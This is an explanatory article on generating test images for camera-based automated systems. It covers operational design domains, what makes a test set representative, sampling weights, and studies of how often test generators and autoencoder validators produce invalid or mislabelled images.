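# Generating test images that represent a system's operating conditions

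## Operating domains, clusters and generated test images

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated system, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. The term comes from automated driving, but developers of trains, aircraft and ships with automated functions have begun to use it too. If a system relies on a camera, its developers have to show that it interprets images correctly throughout the ODD, which requires test images. Road recordings may include very few images of dense fog or heavy snow. A test generator, which is a program that produces new images by altering the pixels of old ones, running a simulator or sampling a generative model, can supply any number of them. However, a generated image is evidence about the system only if it shows conditions within the ODD, and a set of images, however large, supports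 a claim about the whole ODD only if it covers all of it.

A pedestrian detector can illustrate the difference between the terms. It is a neural network that receives one camera image and draws a box around each person in it. It runs in a car that drives itself only on city streets at speeds below 50 km/h.

### The ODD and the place of use

Most definitions of the ODD go back to J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. ASAM, a non-profit that writes standards for car makers, suppliers and research institutes, quotes the J3016 definition in the concept document for its own ODD format. Under this definition, the ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to function. These can include, but are not limited to, restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the required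 presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, writes that earlier definitions relied on ambiguous terms and led to numerous misunderstandings. ASAM warns against one of these, mistaking the ODD for the real world. The ODD describes what the system should be able to handle. If it excludes snow and snow starts to fall, the car has left the ODD, but the ODD itself hasn't changed. ASAM also insists that a feature has only one ODD. For example, if a motorway feature works in fair weather by day and by night, its ODD includes both day and night.

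The standard ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) uses the term target operational domain (TOD) for the set of real-world conditions in which people expect an automated driving system to operate. The ODD specifies one system, whereas the TOD describes an environment in which many different systems may have to run. The standard is unclear about which is larger. A single clause describes the TOD as often larger, the ODD as generally larger for any system that operates within the TOD, and either as possible. These statements are compatible if the first describes what tends to happen and the second describes what a buyer ought to demand.

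Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, read the standard as also allowing a partial overlap between the ODD and the TOD. Suppose the pedestrian detector's ODD includes snow, and an operator puts the car into service in a mild coastal town with a ring road where traffic moves at 70 km/h. The ring road is in the TOD but outside the ODD, so the car needs a safe way to stop or hand over control before it gets there. Snow is in the ODD but never falls in the town. The two domains share only the town's ordinary streets, dry or wet, at low speed. Test images of snow are relevant to the maker's claim about the ODD, but they don't help the operator judge how the car will perform in this town.

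### How engineers write an ODD down

The usual starting point is a list of attributes and permitted values. ISO sorts the attributes into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed things), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Under ISO (2022), a draft of the standard, a maker who lists a general attribute also includes everything beneath it, so the list for a system that can handle only light rain, under 2.5 mm an hour, must specify light rain rather than just rain. The British standards body BSI published an earlier attribute list, PAS 1883, in 2020. Its successor, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), gives guidance on applying the ISO standard.

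A plain list of attributes cannot show that one depends on another. In the ISO draft's example, a system's maximum speed is 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h in rain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore split an ODD into a taxonomy of parameters and their ranges, and an ontology of the relations among them. They consider many of these relations almost impossible to define beforehand, such as those that depend on the weather.

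ASAM's OpenODD format makes all this machine-readable. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 and lists it as the current version. An author can write an ODD as a table, in the driving-scenario language OpenSCENARIO DSL, or in YAML, a text format of indented names and values, with rules that include or exclude conditions. The same model can describe a TOD. ASAM's *Current enrollments* page lists the whole family of standards that includes OpenODD as in "maintenance mode", with small changes continually under way. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a Volkswagen engineer outlined at ASAM's 2026 seminar how the company's affiliate MOIA America implements OpenODD.

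No attribute list can be exhaustive, so an ODD also needs a rule for anything its author left out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) summarises the two modes in ASAM's design. Restrictive mode places anything unmentioned outside the domain, while permissive mode places it inside. If the pedestrian detector's file has no entry for snow, the mode determines whether a generated picture of a snowy street counts as a test of the detector's claimed abilities.

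Once the rules are in a file, a program can check a concrete situation against them. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates YAML into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. In its example, the ODD of a parking assistant includes parking lots that are longer than 12 metres and on a curve. It excludes any place that has a puddle or snow on the surface and is also on the shoulder of the road or partly in the car's own lane. A snow-covered 13-metre lot on a curve and on the shoulder meets both the inclusion and exclusion rules, so the solver reports that it does not fit the ODD. The tool checked up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, so the size of a test set is not a major obstacle. However, the tool takes a list of named values as input, so it does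 not check whether an image actually shows a snow-covered surface, which is the harder problem for generated images.

### Why the boundary has to come from outside the network

A conventional program can begin by rejecting unsuitable input, but nothing in a neural network's structure requires this step. If the pedestrian detector takes images of 1,000 by 600 pixels in three colours, each image consists of 1.8 million numbers. The network accepts any 1.8 million numbers in the right range, whether they represent a city street, a motorway, a kitchen or television static. It performs the same arithmetic on all of them and returns its output, boxes or no boxes, in the same format.

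*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) expresses what developers hope for from a trained network as a conditional probability:

Pr( N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here i is an input, N(i) the network's output, S(i) the correct output, V the set of inputs that the network should handle, and ε the error rate that the developers will tolerate. The condition after the bar restricts the formula to inputs in V, so it sets no limit on errors for other inputs. Developers can train a network to detect unsuitable inputs, but its structure does not separate that check from its main task.

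In that paper, V is the distribution from which the training examples come, whereas people decide what an ODD includes. If the training data accidentally includes some motorway images, the detector may do quite well on motorways even though they are outside its ODD. If the recording car was never driven in fog, the ODD may still include fog, and the detector may fail there without any visible sign. A tester cannot tell from the network or its training set which of these cases matters.

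### Condition cells and feature clusters

Testers usually divide an ODD into parts, and the word "cluster" can refer to two different ways of doing this.

People can define the parts of an operating domain in advance. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues choose variables such as weather and road type, divide each into levels, and treat every combination of levels, such as rainy, urban and night, as a condition cell. Their worked example has five variables with two levels each (clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, speed up to 50 km/h or above), which gives 2⁵ = 32 cells. The pedestrian detector's road type and speed are fixed, so its domain has eight cells, one for each combination of the other three variables. Experts largely decide where to divide each variable, unless a standard for the field specifies it. Coarse levels hide a lot of variation,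 since "adverse" weather puts drizzle and a blizzard in the same cell.

An algorithm can also find the parts in the images. A neural network summarises each image as a list of numbers, its embedding, and images with similar embeddings form a feature cluster. The cluster has no name, and it may not be obvious what its images share. Methods that search for groups of images on which a model does badly have the same problem. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) includes results from one of these methods, Spotlight, on a large collection of celebrity portraits. In one group of 4,050 images, the classifier was wrong about 92% of the time, compared with 1.5% on the images outside the five worst groups. Spotlight doesn't describe what the portraits in that group have in common.

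Operating-domain cells and clusters can group the same images differently. For example, the cell "wet road, city, night" may contain both shopping streets where the asphalt reflects signs and headlights and unlit side streets where the water is barely visible. An algorithm that groups images by their features might put the shopping streets with dry roads under a low sun, because both have bright streaks on the ground. It might put the side streets with dry side streets, because both are mostly black. The cell would then be split between two clusters that each mix wet and dry roads. A tester could sample both clusters without getting a wet road, or fill the cell with only shopping streets. A weather record can confirm that an image belongs to the cell but not which cluster it belongs to, because the cluster boundaries depend on the network that produced the embeddings.

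### Four questions to ask of generated images

For any generator, a tester has to check whether each image is valid, whether it lies inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether its label is right, and whether the whole set covers or represents the ODD. The checks follow this order because an image that nobody can make out has no conditions to compare with the ODD and no correct label, and only images that pass the first three checks should count toward the set's coverage.

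An image is valid if a person can recognise it as a proper input for the task and label it. If a generator adds so much noise to a street scene that people cannot agree whether anyone is standing at the kerb, a pedestrian detector's failure to find someone is not evidence of a fault. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that people judge validity by an image's meaning, whereas automatic checks, called validators, often measure its closeness to the training data. Faint noise behind a legible handwritten digit can therefore change a validator's decision.

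A test image must also belong to the system's ODD. A sharp, realistic picture of a man beside a broken-down car on a motorway is valid, but it lies outside the pedestrian detector's ODD. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, define an outlier as data irrelevant for the operation, so the same picture would belong in the test set of a motorway system. ISO also calls for tests outside the ODD, to make sure that the car does not drive itself there, but an error on such an image does not count against the detector's performance within its domain. Some conditions are barely visible in the picture. A simulated city street looks much the same whether the virtual car was moving at 40 km/h or at 70, but at 70 the image is outside the ODD. The tester needs the generator's settings to detect this, because inspecting the image is not enough. Cappi and colleagues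 recommend in general that test data be traceable to the ODD.

Generators usually keep the starting image's label, on the assumption that the alteration has not changed the correct answer. Suppose a generative model turns an empty daytime street, labelled as having no pedestrians, into a rainy night scene and also adds a woman with an umbrella. The new image is valid and inside the domain, but its label is now wrong. If the detector misses the woman, its output matches the label and the test records a success. Such errors are hard to find because a full check of a large dataset is costly, as Cappi and colleagues note, and people often re-examine only the labels of the images on which the model did worst. They would not re-examine this one, because the model's output was scored as correct.

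A test set can be inadequate even when every image in it is sound. Ten thousand correctly labelled daytime pictures of city streets below 50 km/h occupy at most four of the detector's eight condition cells. Coverage, the share of cells with at least one test case, is then at most 50%, and another ninety thousand daytime pictures cannot raise it above that. Eight well-chosen images would bring it to 100%, so full coverage is a weak requirement. Representing the domain is usually a stronger one, but it has several competing meanings. In one of them, which Cappi and colleagues recommend for measuring performance in operation, conditions must appear in the proportions that the system will meet. Full coverage also does not guarantee variety within each cell. If every night picture comes from the same simulated street, all eight cells can be covered even though the detector has been tested on only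 one street at night.

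## What "representative" can mean

Suppose the pedestrian detector operates only in three conditions, spending 90% of its time in clear daylight, 9% in rain and 1% in fog at night. A tester who wants a representative set of about 1,000 images could choose 900 in clear daylight, 90 in rain and 10 in fog at night. She could also choose 333 of each, a few ordinary street scenes, or a random sample of the car's recordings. Each of these sets is representative in some accepted sense, but they support different conclusions about the detector.

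In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller classified the uses of "representative". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) starts from their list of six. A tester can act on four of these meanings: a miniature of the population, coverage of its variety, a typical or ideal case, and the absence of selective forces, which in practice means a random draw. Another use is mere praise, with no reason given for calling the data representative. The remaining one, which Kruskal and Mosteller recommended, is as a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer goes on to describe.

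### The meanings and who uses them

A miniature contains each kind of case in the same proportion as the population. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær had this in mind when he proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, quote his comparison of the population and the sample to a large and a small barrel holding the same mixture. They also explain that no sample can match its population in every respect, because nobody can check every variable and the match would have to extend to all combinations of variables. A sample is therefore a miniature only with respect to variables that somebody chose. The set of 900, 90 and 10 images is a miniature with respect to weather, but if every pedestrian in it is an adult, it isn't one with respect to age.

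Coverage requires every relevant kind to be present, in any proportion. The 900/90/10 set and the equal set both cover all three conditions. To distinguish such sets, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measure diversity, for instance by the Shannon entropy −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of images that show condition i. The entropy is about 0.36 for the proportional set and 1.10 for the equal set, the maximum for three conditions. Some fairness researchers also ask for equal numbers of each kind. Chasalow and Levy cite Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who use "user-representative" for datasets in which every subgroup of users has equal representation.

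A typical case is one close to the average or to an ideal. In image collections, it may be the picture nearest the centre of a feature cluster, and the spread of the cluster indicates how well that picture represents the rest. Choosing a typical case can hide variation. The sociologists Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 study *Middletown* partly because they thought it as representative as possible of American life. Chasalow and Levy recount that the Lynds also admitted that the city's small Black and foreign-born population was unusual for an industrial city, and that they left Black residents out of their results. For the detector, the typical image is a clear street with an adult crossing it, which can't test how well the detector works in fog.

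In the random sense, a sample is representative because of how it was chosen, whatever it contains. Early statisticians wanted every member of the population to have nearly the same chance of selection. Jerzy Neyman relaxed this in 1934, when he argued that the term "representative" fits a method better than a sample. Under the theory that grew from his work, the chances can be unequal as long as the statistician knows them and can correct for them with weights. A sound method can still produce a poor sample. If 1% of the images from the detector's operation show fog, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them.

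Finally, "representative" can mean that the data are good enough for a stated purpose. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that a small, lopsided set can refute a claim that something is absent or universal, although it supports no further inference about the population. For example, one valid fog image in which the detector misses a pedestrian refutes the claim that it never misses anyone in fog.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard extend Kruskal and Mosteller's list with cases where a paper doesn't discuss representativeness, and with a meaning they call the "copycat", which covers synthetic data. A developer can generate synthetic data to imitate the real distribution or to depart from it. SynthBio, a collection of synthetic biographies, is deliberately more balanced by gender and nationality than the real biographies it was modelled on. A generator of street scenes can likewise produce a miniature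 or an even spread, so a tester can't tell which one they have from the description "representative synthetic data".

### What machine-learning papers claim

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, and 32 at ICCV 2021, a computer-vision conference. They recorded every meaning that each paper used. Coverage was by far the most common substantive meaning, appearing in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, usually as a claim that the data are diverse. Only 14% and 31%, respectively, claimed that their data were a miniature. Selective forces came up in 38% and 22%, mostly where a paper admitted to them, for example by saying that a study's participants were students at the researchers' own university. Twelve papers across the two conferences simply asserted that their data were representative.

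One paper about hateful posts says that keyword searches sacrifice "representative coverage". The phrase there means that a dataset has the same proportions as real traffic, but a reader who took "coverage" literally would understand almost the opposite.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also compared the two main meanings in an experiment on US census data. They trained models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from attributes such as age, education and hours worked. Each training sample contained 31,306 Californians and was either a miniature of the population by age, sex and race or a coverage sample that favoured people unlike their neighbours in the data. The miniature did better on other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.792, almost the same as training on the full data, compared with 0.832 for the coverage sample. When they applied the models to the other 49 states and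 Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%.

The experiment concerned data for training simple models, so it is only indirect evidence about test images. According to the paper, sampling that is spread across the feature space may also not balance the groups people care about, for the same reason that feature clusters can mix wet and dry roads.

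### The wording of standards and law

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, uses the proportional definition. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quote it, data are representative if their distribution corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured, and if they are free of biases. Both conditions are open to interpretation. "Environment" could mean the ODD or the TOD (the conditions of actual use). Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the overlap of the two, which would exclude snow for the car in the coastal town.

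Chasalow and Levy point out that "representation bias" can refer to a sample whose proportions differ from the true ones, or to a model doing worse on small groups even when the proportions are right. A tester who adds images of a rare condition such as fog to address the second problem creates the first, because fog then makes up a larger share of the sample than it does in operation.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) avoids some of this confusion by using two terms in its guidance for machine-learning components, which Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. Completeness means that the data span the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representativeness means that they follow the distribution prescribed for the component's inputs. The test data need both, but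 EASA doesn't prescribe numerical thresholds for representativeness. The equal set of images is complete but, measured against the 90/9/1 split, unrepresentative. It would be representative if the developer had prescribed equal thirds. Someone would then have to judge whether that prescription was reasonable, which is why Stefani and colleagues want developers to record where each target distribution came from.

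Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. The Act's definition of intended purpose, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states, which is close to an ODD. Article 10 sets no figure for "sufficiently" and doesn't specify whether representativeness should be judged by proportions or coverage.

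The duty falls on providers, meaning those who develop a high-risk system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. However, it doesn't apply directly to most of the vehicles in which the detector might run. The EU's laws on cars, trains and civil aircraft are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by that section from most of the Act, including Article 10. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. Article 10 does apply to AI in products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts, but the amended Act lets the Commission limit it where the product's own legislation protects people at least as well.

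The start date for the high-risk duties has also moved. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed areas of use, such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the legislators rejected a Commission proposal to make the start depend on whether standards and compliance tools were ready.

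### Three conditions and two test sets

The difference between proportions and coverage becomes concrete once the detector has error rates. Suppose each image contains one pedestrian, and the detector misses 1% of them in clear daylight, 5% in rain and 40% in fog at night. Its true overall miss rate in operation is then

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.90% + 0.45% + 0.40% = 1.75%.

Fog accounts for 1% of the operating time and almost a quarter of the misses.

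The proportional set of 1,000 images should produce about 17 or 18 misses, so its raw miss rate estimates the 1.75% directly. But it contains only ten fog images. If the detector misses the pedestrian in four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate in fog runs from roughly 12% to 74%. The tester would know that fog is a problem but not how serious it is.

The equal set measures the miss rate in fog to within about 5 percentage points either way. Its raw overall rate is (1% + 5% + 40%) / 3 = 15.3%, almost nine times the true figure, because a third of its images show fog. The tester can correct this by weighting. She multiplies the miss rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs in operation and adds up the results, which brings the estimate back to 1.75%. The standard error of such a weighted estimate is

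√( Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ ),

where wᵢ is the frequency of condition i in operation, pᵢ its miss rate and nᵢ the number of test images that show it. This comes to about 0.50 percentage points for the equal set and 0.39 for the proportional one. The equal set is less precise mainly because it has 333 clear images instead of 900, and clear days have 90% of the weight.

The best split for estimating the overall rate differs from both of these. Under Neyman's theory, each condition gets images in proportion to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), so a condition gets more images if it is common or if its results vary a lot. Here that means 785 clear images, 172 with rain and 43 with fog.

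| | Proportional | Equal | Neyman's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, rain and fog images | 900, 90, 10 | 333, 333, 333 | 785, 172, 43 |
| Expected raw miss rate | 1.75% | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| Expected weighted miss rate | 1.75% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Standard error of the weighted rate | 0.39 points | 0.50 points | 0.36 points |
| Approximate 95% interval for fog | 12% to 74% | 35% to 45% | 25% to 55% |

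A set with the wrong proportions can therefore estimate the overall rate slightly better than a proportional one, if the tester knows how often each condition occurs and has a rough idea of the miss rates beforehand. The proportional set supports a claim about average performance but provides very little information about fog. The equal set supports a separate claim for each condition, but its results must be weighted to support a claim about the average. It would be wrong to report the equal set's raw 15.3% as the detector's miss rate on the road, or to use the proportional set's 1.75% to reassure people who drive on foggy nights.

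### Can anyone show that a sample is representative?

All these calculations take the figures of 90%, 9% and 1% as given. In practice nobody knows them exactly, and some engineers think this undermines the whole idea. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and others, defines a representative sample by its proportions. It then argues that it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

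Delseny and colleagues consider images an especially hard case because comparing two distributions requires meaningful variables, and single pixels aren't meaningful. They mention a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms as a favourable exception. All the images show the same part of the body, the hospitals captured them under controlled conditions, and most of the variation comes from known factors such as age and body size, so researchers can sample by those factors. For video of open surroundings, they regard a similar approach as futile unless the developer severely restricts the ODD. They think a tester can sometimes detect that a set is unrepresentative, for example when new inputs look unlike anything in it. The group could not agree on whether to require only the test data to be representative. That requirement would be easier to satisfy, but developers might then discover late that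 their training data was poor.

The objection is too broad. Pollsters don't know the distribution of opinions in advance, but they can estimate it from a random sample with a known margin of error. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who argued that only a random sample allows an inference from variables that have been checked to those that can't be. But a random sample requires access to the population, and a tester can draw at random from last year's recordings but not from next year's traffic. The difficulty is greater with generated images, because a random sample of a generator's output represents the generator's distribution, which may not resemble the domain's. Sampling at random does not help to establish whether it does.

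Some purposes don't require a sample to match the population's proportions. In a dispute among epidemiologists that Chasalow and Levy describe, one side held that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples but studies of cause and effect do not. The other side defended the scientific value of describing populations. A tester who asks whether fog makes the detector miss more people is asking a causal question. She needs enough images with and without fog, but the answer doesn't depend on how often fog occurs.

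A tester can put bounds on the overall miss rate even if she knows the frequencies of some conditions only roughly. Suppose she knows that rain makes up 9% of operation but only that fog makes up between 0.5% and 2%. With the miss rates above, the overall rate must then lie between about 1.6% and 2.1%. If she knows nothing about the frequencies, it can lie anywhere from 1% to 40%. An unknown distribution therefore weakens claims about the average, to a degree that she can calculate, but does not affect claims about each condition.

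This reply has a limit because conditions also vary within a cell. If all 333 fog images come from a simulator with a single density setting, the 40% applies only to that setting. The tester can divide fog into finer levels, but each new level needs its own images, so she can't keep dividing indefinitely.

Delseny and colleagues point to a stopping rule from ecology, the rarefaction curve. Ecologists plot the number of species found against the number of samples taken, and sample until the curve flattens. A tester could do the same with kinds of foggy scene. For recorded images, a flat curve suggests that more driving on the same routes would find few new kinds. For generated images, it may only mean that the generator has stopped producing new kinds, which can happen long before the tester has seen every kind of fog in the ODD.

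## Digits and house numbers: do generated images stay inside the input domain?

The first test generators for neural networks did not check whether the images they produced were valid. DeepXplore, presented by Kexin Pei and colleagues in 2017, takes an ordinary image, called a seed, and alters it step by step until several networks trained on the same data disagree about it. At least one of them must then be wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. A year later, DeepTest used altered images to test self-driving cars. Both tools were also designed to raise neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. Neuron coverage was modeled on a long-standing measure in ordinary software testing, the share of a program's statements that the tests run.

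By these standards, any image that made a network fail or activated another neuron was a success. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa ran DeepXplore and two other generators on eight networks. On average, a validator rejected 42% of the images as invalid. In a network of 52 neurons that reads handwritten digits, DeepXplore's valid images activated 20 neurons and its invalid images activated 29, so a tester who wanted high coverage would have kept the invalid ones. Across all the networks, generators and four measures of coverage, the invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons.

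But the 42% figure comes from an automated validator. Whether people would also have rejected those images depends on how the generator makes them and how the validator works.

### Three ways to make a new digit

Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella, in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, sort generators into three families.

The oldest family of methods changes the pixels of existing images, called seeds. DeepXplore brightens or darkens a whole image or covers part of it, and a similar tool, DLFuzz, adds faint noise. These tools can produce only images close to their seeds. Cameras also rarely produce such corruptions unless they malfunction, so Riccio and Tonella consider the method more relevant to security testing, where an attacker might alter the pixels on purpose.

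Another family of tools uses a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Similar vectors usually produce similar images, so a tool can vary an image by altering its vector. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the vector. Feature Perturbations alters the output of the model's first layers, which control larger features of the image, and keeps the values within the range observed in training. The results can be very different from any existing image, but their quality depends on the generative model and its training data.

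The remaining family of methods edits a description of the object. DeepJanus represents a handwritten digit as a curve in vector graphics, moves the points that control the curve, and converts the result back into pixels. This requires a good description of the object, and Riccio and Tonella found no suitable one for complex photographs.

### How an autoencoder checks an image

Riccio and Tonella compared two validators, both built on a variational autoencoder (VAE). This is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. More precisely, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the vector, and the decoder receives a random draw z from that distribution. Training minimises

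reconstruction error(x, x̂) + KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

where x is the original image, x̂ the rebuilt one and q(z | x) the encoder's distribution for x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that distribution is from a standard normal one. This second term gives the latent space a regular shape.

The latent vector is usually much smaller than the image, so the VAE can't simply copy every pixel. It relies on regularities in the training images, such as pale strokes on a black background, and usually rebuilds images without those regularities less accurately. To use it as a validator, a tester

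1. trains the VAE on the same images as the system under test,
2. passes each generated image through the encoder and the decoder,
3. measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the one that went in, and
4. rejects the image if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The two validators differ mainly in how they set the threshold. DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation), the method of Dola and colleagues, needs a dataset of anomalous images that are the same size as the valid ones but show different things. They used pictures of clothing for handwritten digits, and animals and vehicles for house numbers. DAIV's decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel, so the score is the probability of producing the original image, and higher is better. The tester scores the valid and anomalous images, tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, 2PR / (P + R),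 where P is the share of accepted images that are valid and R is the share of valid images that are accepted.

Dola and colleagues reached an F-measure of 0.99 for digits and 0.94 for house numbers. These are good results for distinguishing digits from images of shirts, and house numbers from images of horses. Validating generated images is harder because most of the doubtful ones are damaged digits.

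SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues designed to predict misbehaviour in self-driving cars, needs no anomalies. It records the reconstruction errors on the training images and fits a Gamma distribution to them, a skewed curve for positive quantities. The tester then chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms α, and the threshold θ is the value for which

Pr( E > θ ) = α

where E is the reconstruction error of an ordinary image. Riccio and Tonella set α to 0.01%, so SelfOracle should wrongly reject about one ordinary image in 10,000. This is a lenient setting. A higher α would catch more bad images but also reject more good ones.

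### What 220 people recognised

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three collections of images. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits on a black background. SVHN contains 600,000 colour pictures of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, sometimes with a neighbouring digit in view. ImageNet-1K contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each tool produced 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, and every tool except DeepJanus produced 20 for ImageNet-1K. Every MNIST and SVHN image was meant to show a 5, and every ImageNet-1K image a pizza. The classifier under test got all of these images wrong, because each tool keeps generating images until it finds ones that the classifier mislabels.

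The researchers then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing platform. Two people looked at each image and either chose a category or answered that it showed no digit, house number or real-world object. If they disagreed about whether an image was valid, the researchers left it out of the human results. Each survey also included one question with an obvious answer, to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

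The validators accepted 84% of the images on average and agreed with the human verdict on 78%. These averages hide large differences between generators. The results for house numbers show this best:

| Generator | SelfOracle accepted | People recognised | Of those, still a 5 | Usable tests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 99% | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% | 6 |
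| Feature Perturbations | 100% | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 1% | 61% | 9% | 4 |

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the number of images that both people considered valid and that still showed a 5. The total is 114 of 500.

For handwritten digits, SelfOracle accepted 35% of the DeepXplore images, whereas people judged 81% valid. On ImageNet, it accepted all the Sinvad images, but people judged only 60% valid. That 60% is based on very little data, because the assessors agreed on only 10 of the 20 images and judged six of those valid.

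The study used one target class per collection and only images that fooled a classifier. Riccio and Tonella had earlier found that such images are more likely to be invalid when the classifier is good, so a tester with an excellent network should expect more of its apparent failures to come from invalid images.

### Where the validators went wrong

SelfOracle rejected all but one of the house numbers from DeepJanus, including all 46 that people could read. DeepJanus drew them with the same kind of curve it used for handwritten digits, so they were black-and-white outlines, but SelfOracle's VAE had learned only from colour photographs. Some DeepXplore digits failed for a similar reason, because the tool had changed the background, which is always black in the training images.

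The validators also made the opposite error, accepting images whose familiar textures made no sense together. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it can rebuild almost any small patch of a photograph. Both validators accepted some Sinvad images that were patchworks of such fragments, although people saw no real object in them. DAIV's anomalies for ImageNet were portraits of celebrities, which contain much the same edges and textures as other photographs, so no threshold separated the two sets well. Dola and colleagues had avoided datasets with a related problem, noting that a VAE trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 can score house numbers higher than its own training images.

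The 78% agreement looks less reassuring for the invalid images alone. Across the three collections, the assessors agreed that 95 images were invalid. SelfOracle rejected 29 of them, all house numbers from DeepJanus, and it rejected nearly every DeepJanus house number. DAIV rejected 40. Both accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore digits that people could not recognise. Some of these were probably the nearly white or nearly black images that DeepXplore's brightness setting produces, and a nearly black image may be easy to rebuild for a network that has learned to draw black backgrounds. On ImageNet, neither validator rejected anything, so their 87% agreement with people is just the share of images that people judged valid.

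A validator's mistakes matter even more when it guides the search for new images. Dola and colleagues added the DAIV score to the objective that DeepXplore maximises. The combined tool produced 5.6 times as many acceptable digits as DeepXplore alone and 1.6 times as many house numbers, and the average time per acceptable image fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But they also used DAIV to judge which images were acceptable. If DAIV wrongly accepts some kinds of meaningless image, a search for high scores may find more of them.

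### When a 5 turns into a 1

Neither validator checks the label. Among the Sinvad house numbers that people considered valid, only 9% still showed a 5. Others had become perfectly good pictures of another digit, such as a 1. If the classifier reads a 1 where the stored label is 5, the test records an error, but the classifier is right. (When a generator adds an unlabelled woman to a street, the wrong label has the opposite effect and hides a real error.)

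The results for handwritten digits were better, but still poor for tools that use a latent space. People recognised all of the Sinvad digits on which they agreed and 99% of those from Feature Perturbations, but only 58% and 54% of the valid digits, respectively, kept their label, compared with 93% for DeepJanus. A small step in latent space can change a digit's identity as easily as its slant. These tools look for steps that change the classifier's answer, and the easiest way to do that is to change the digit itself.

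*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) examined whether better generative models solve this problem. It compared a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell real images from artificial ones. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, with some additional training on each collection.

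All three worked with the same search procedure. It starts from a latent vector whose image the classifier gets right and makes 25 slightly different copies. For each resulting image x, it computes

fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max σ_other(x)

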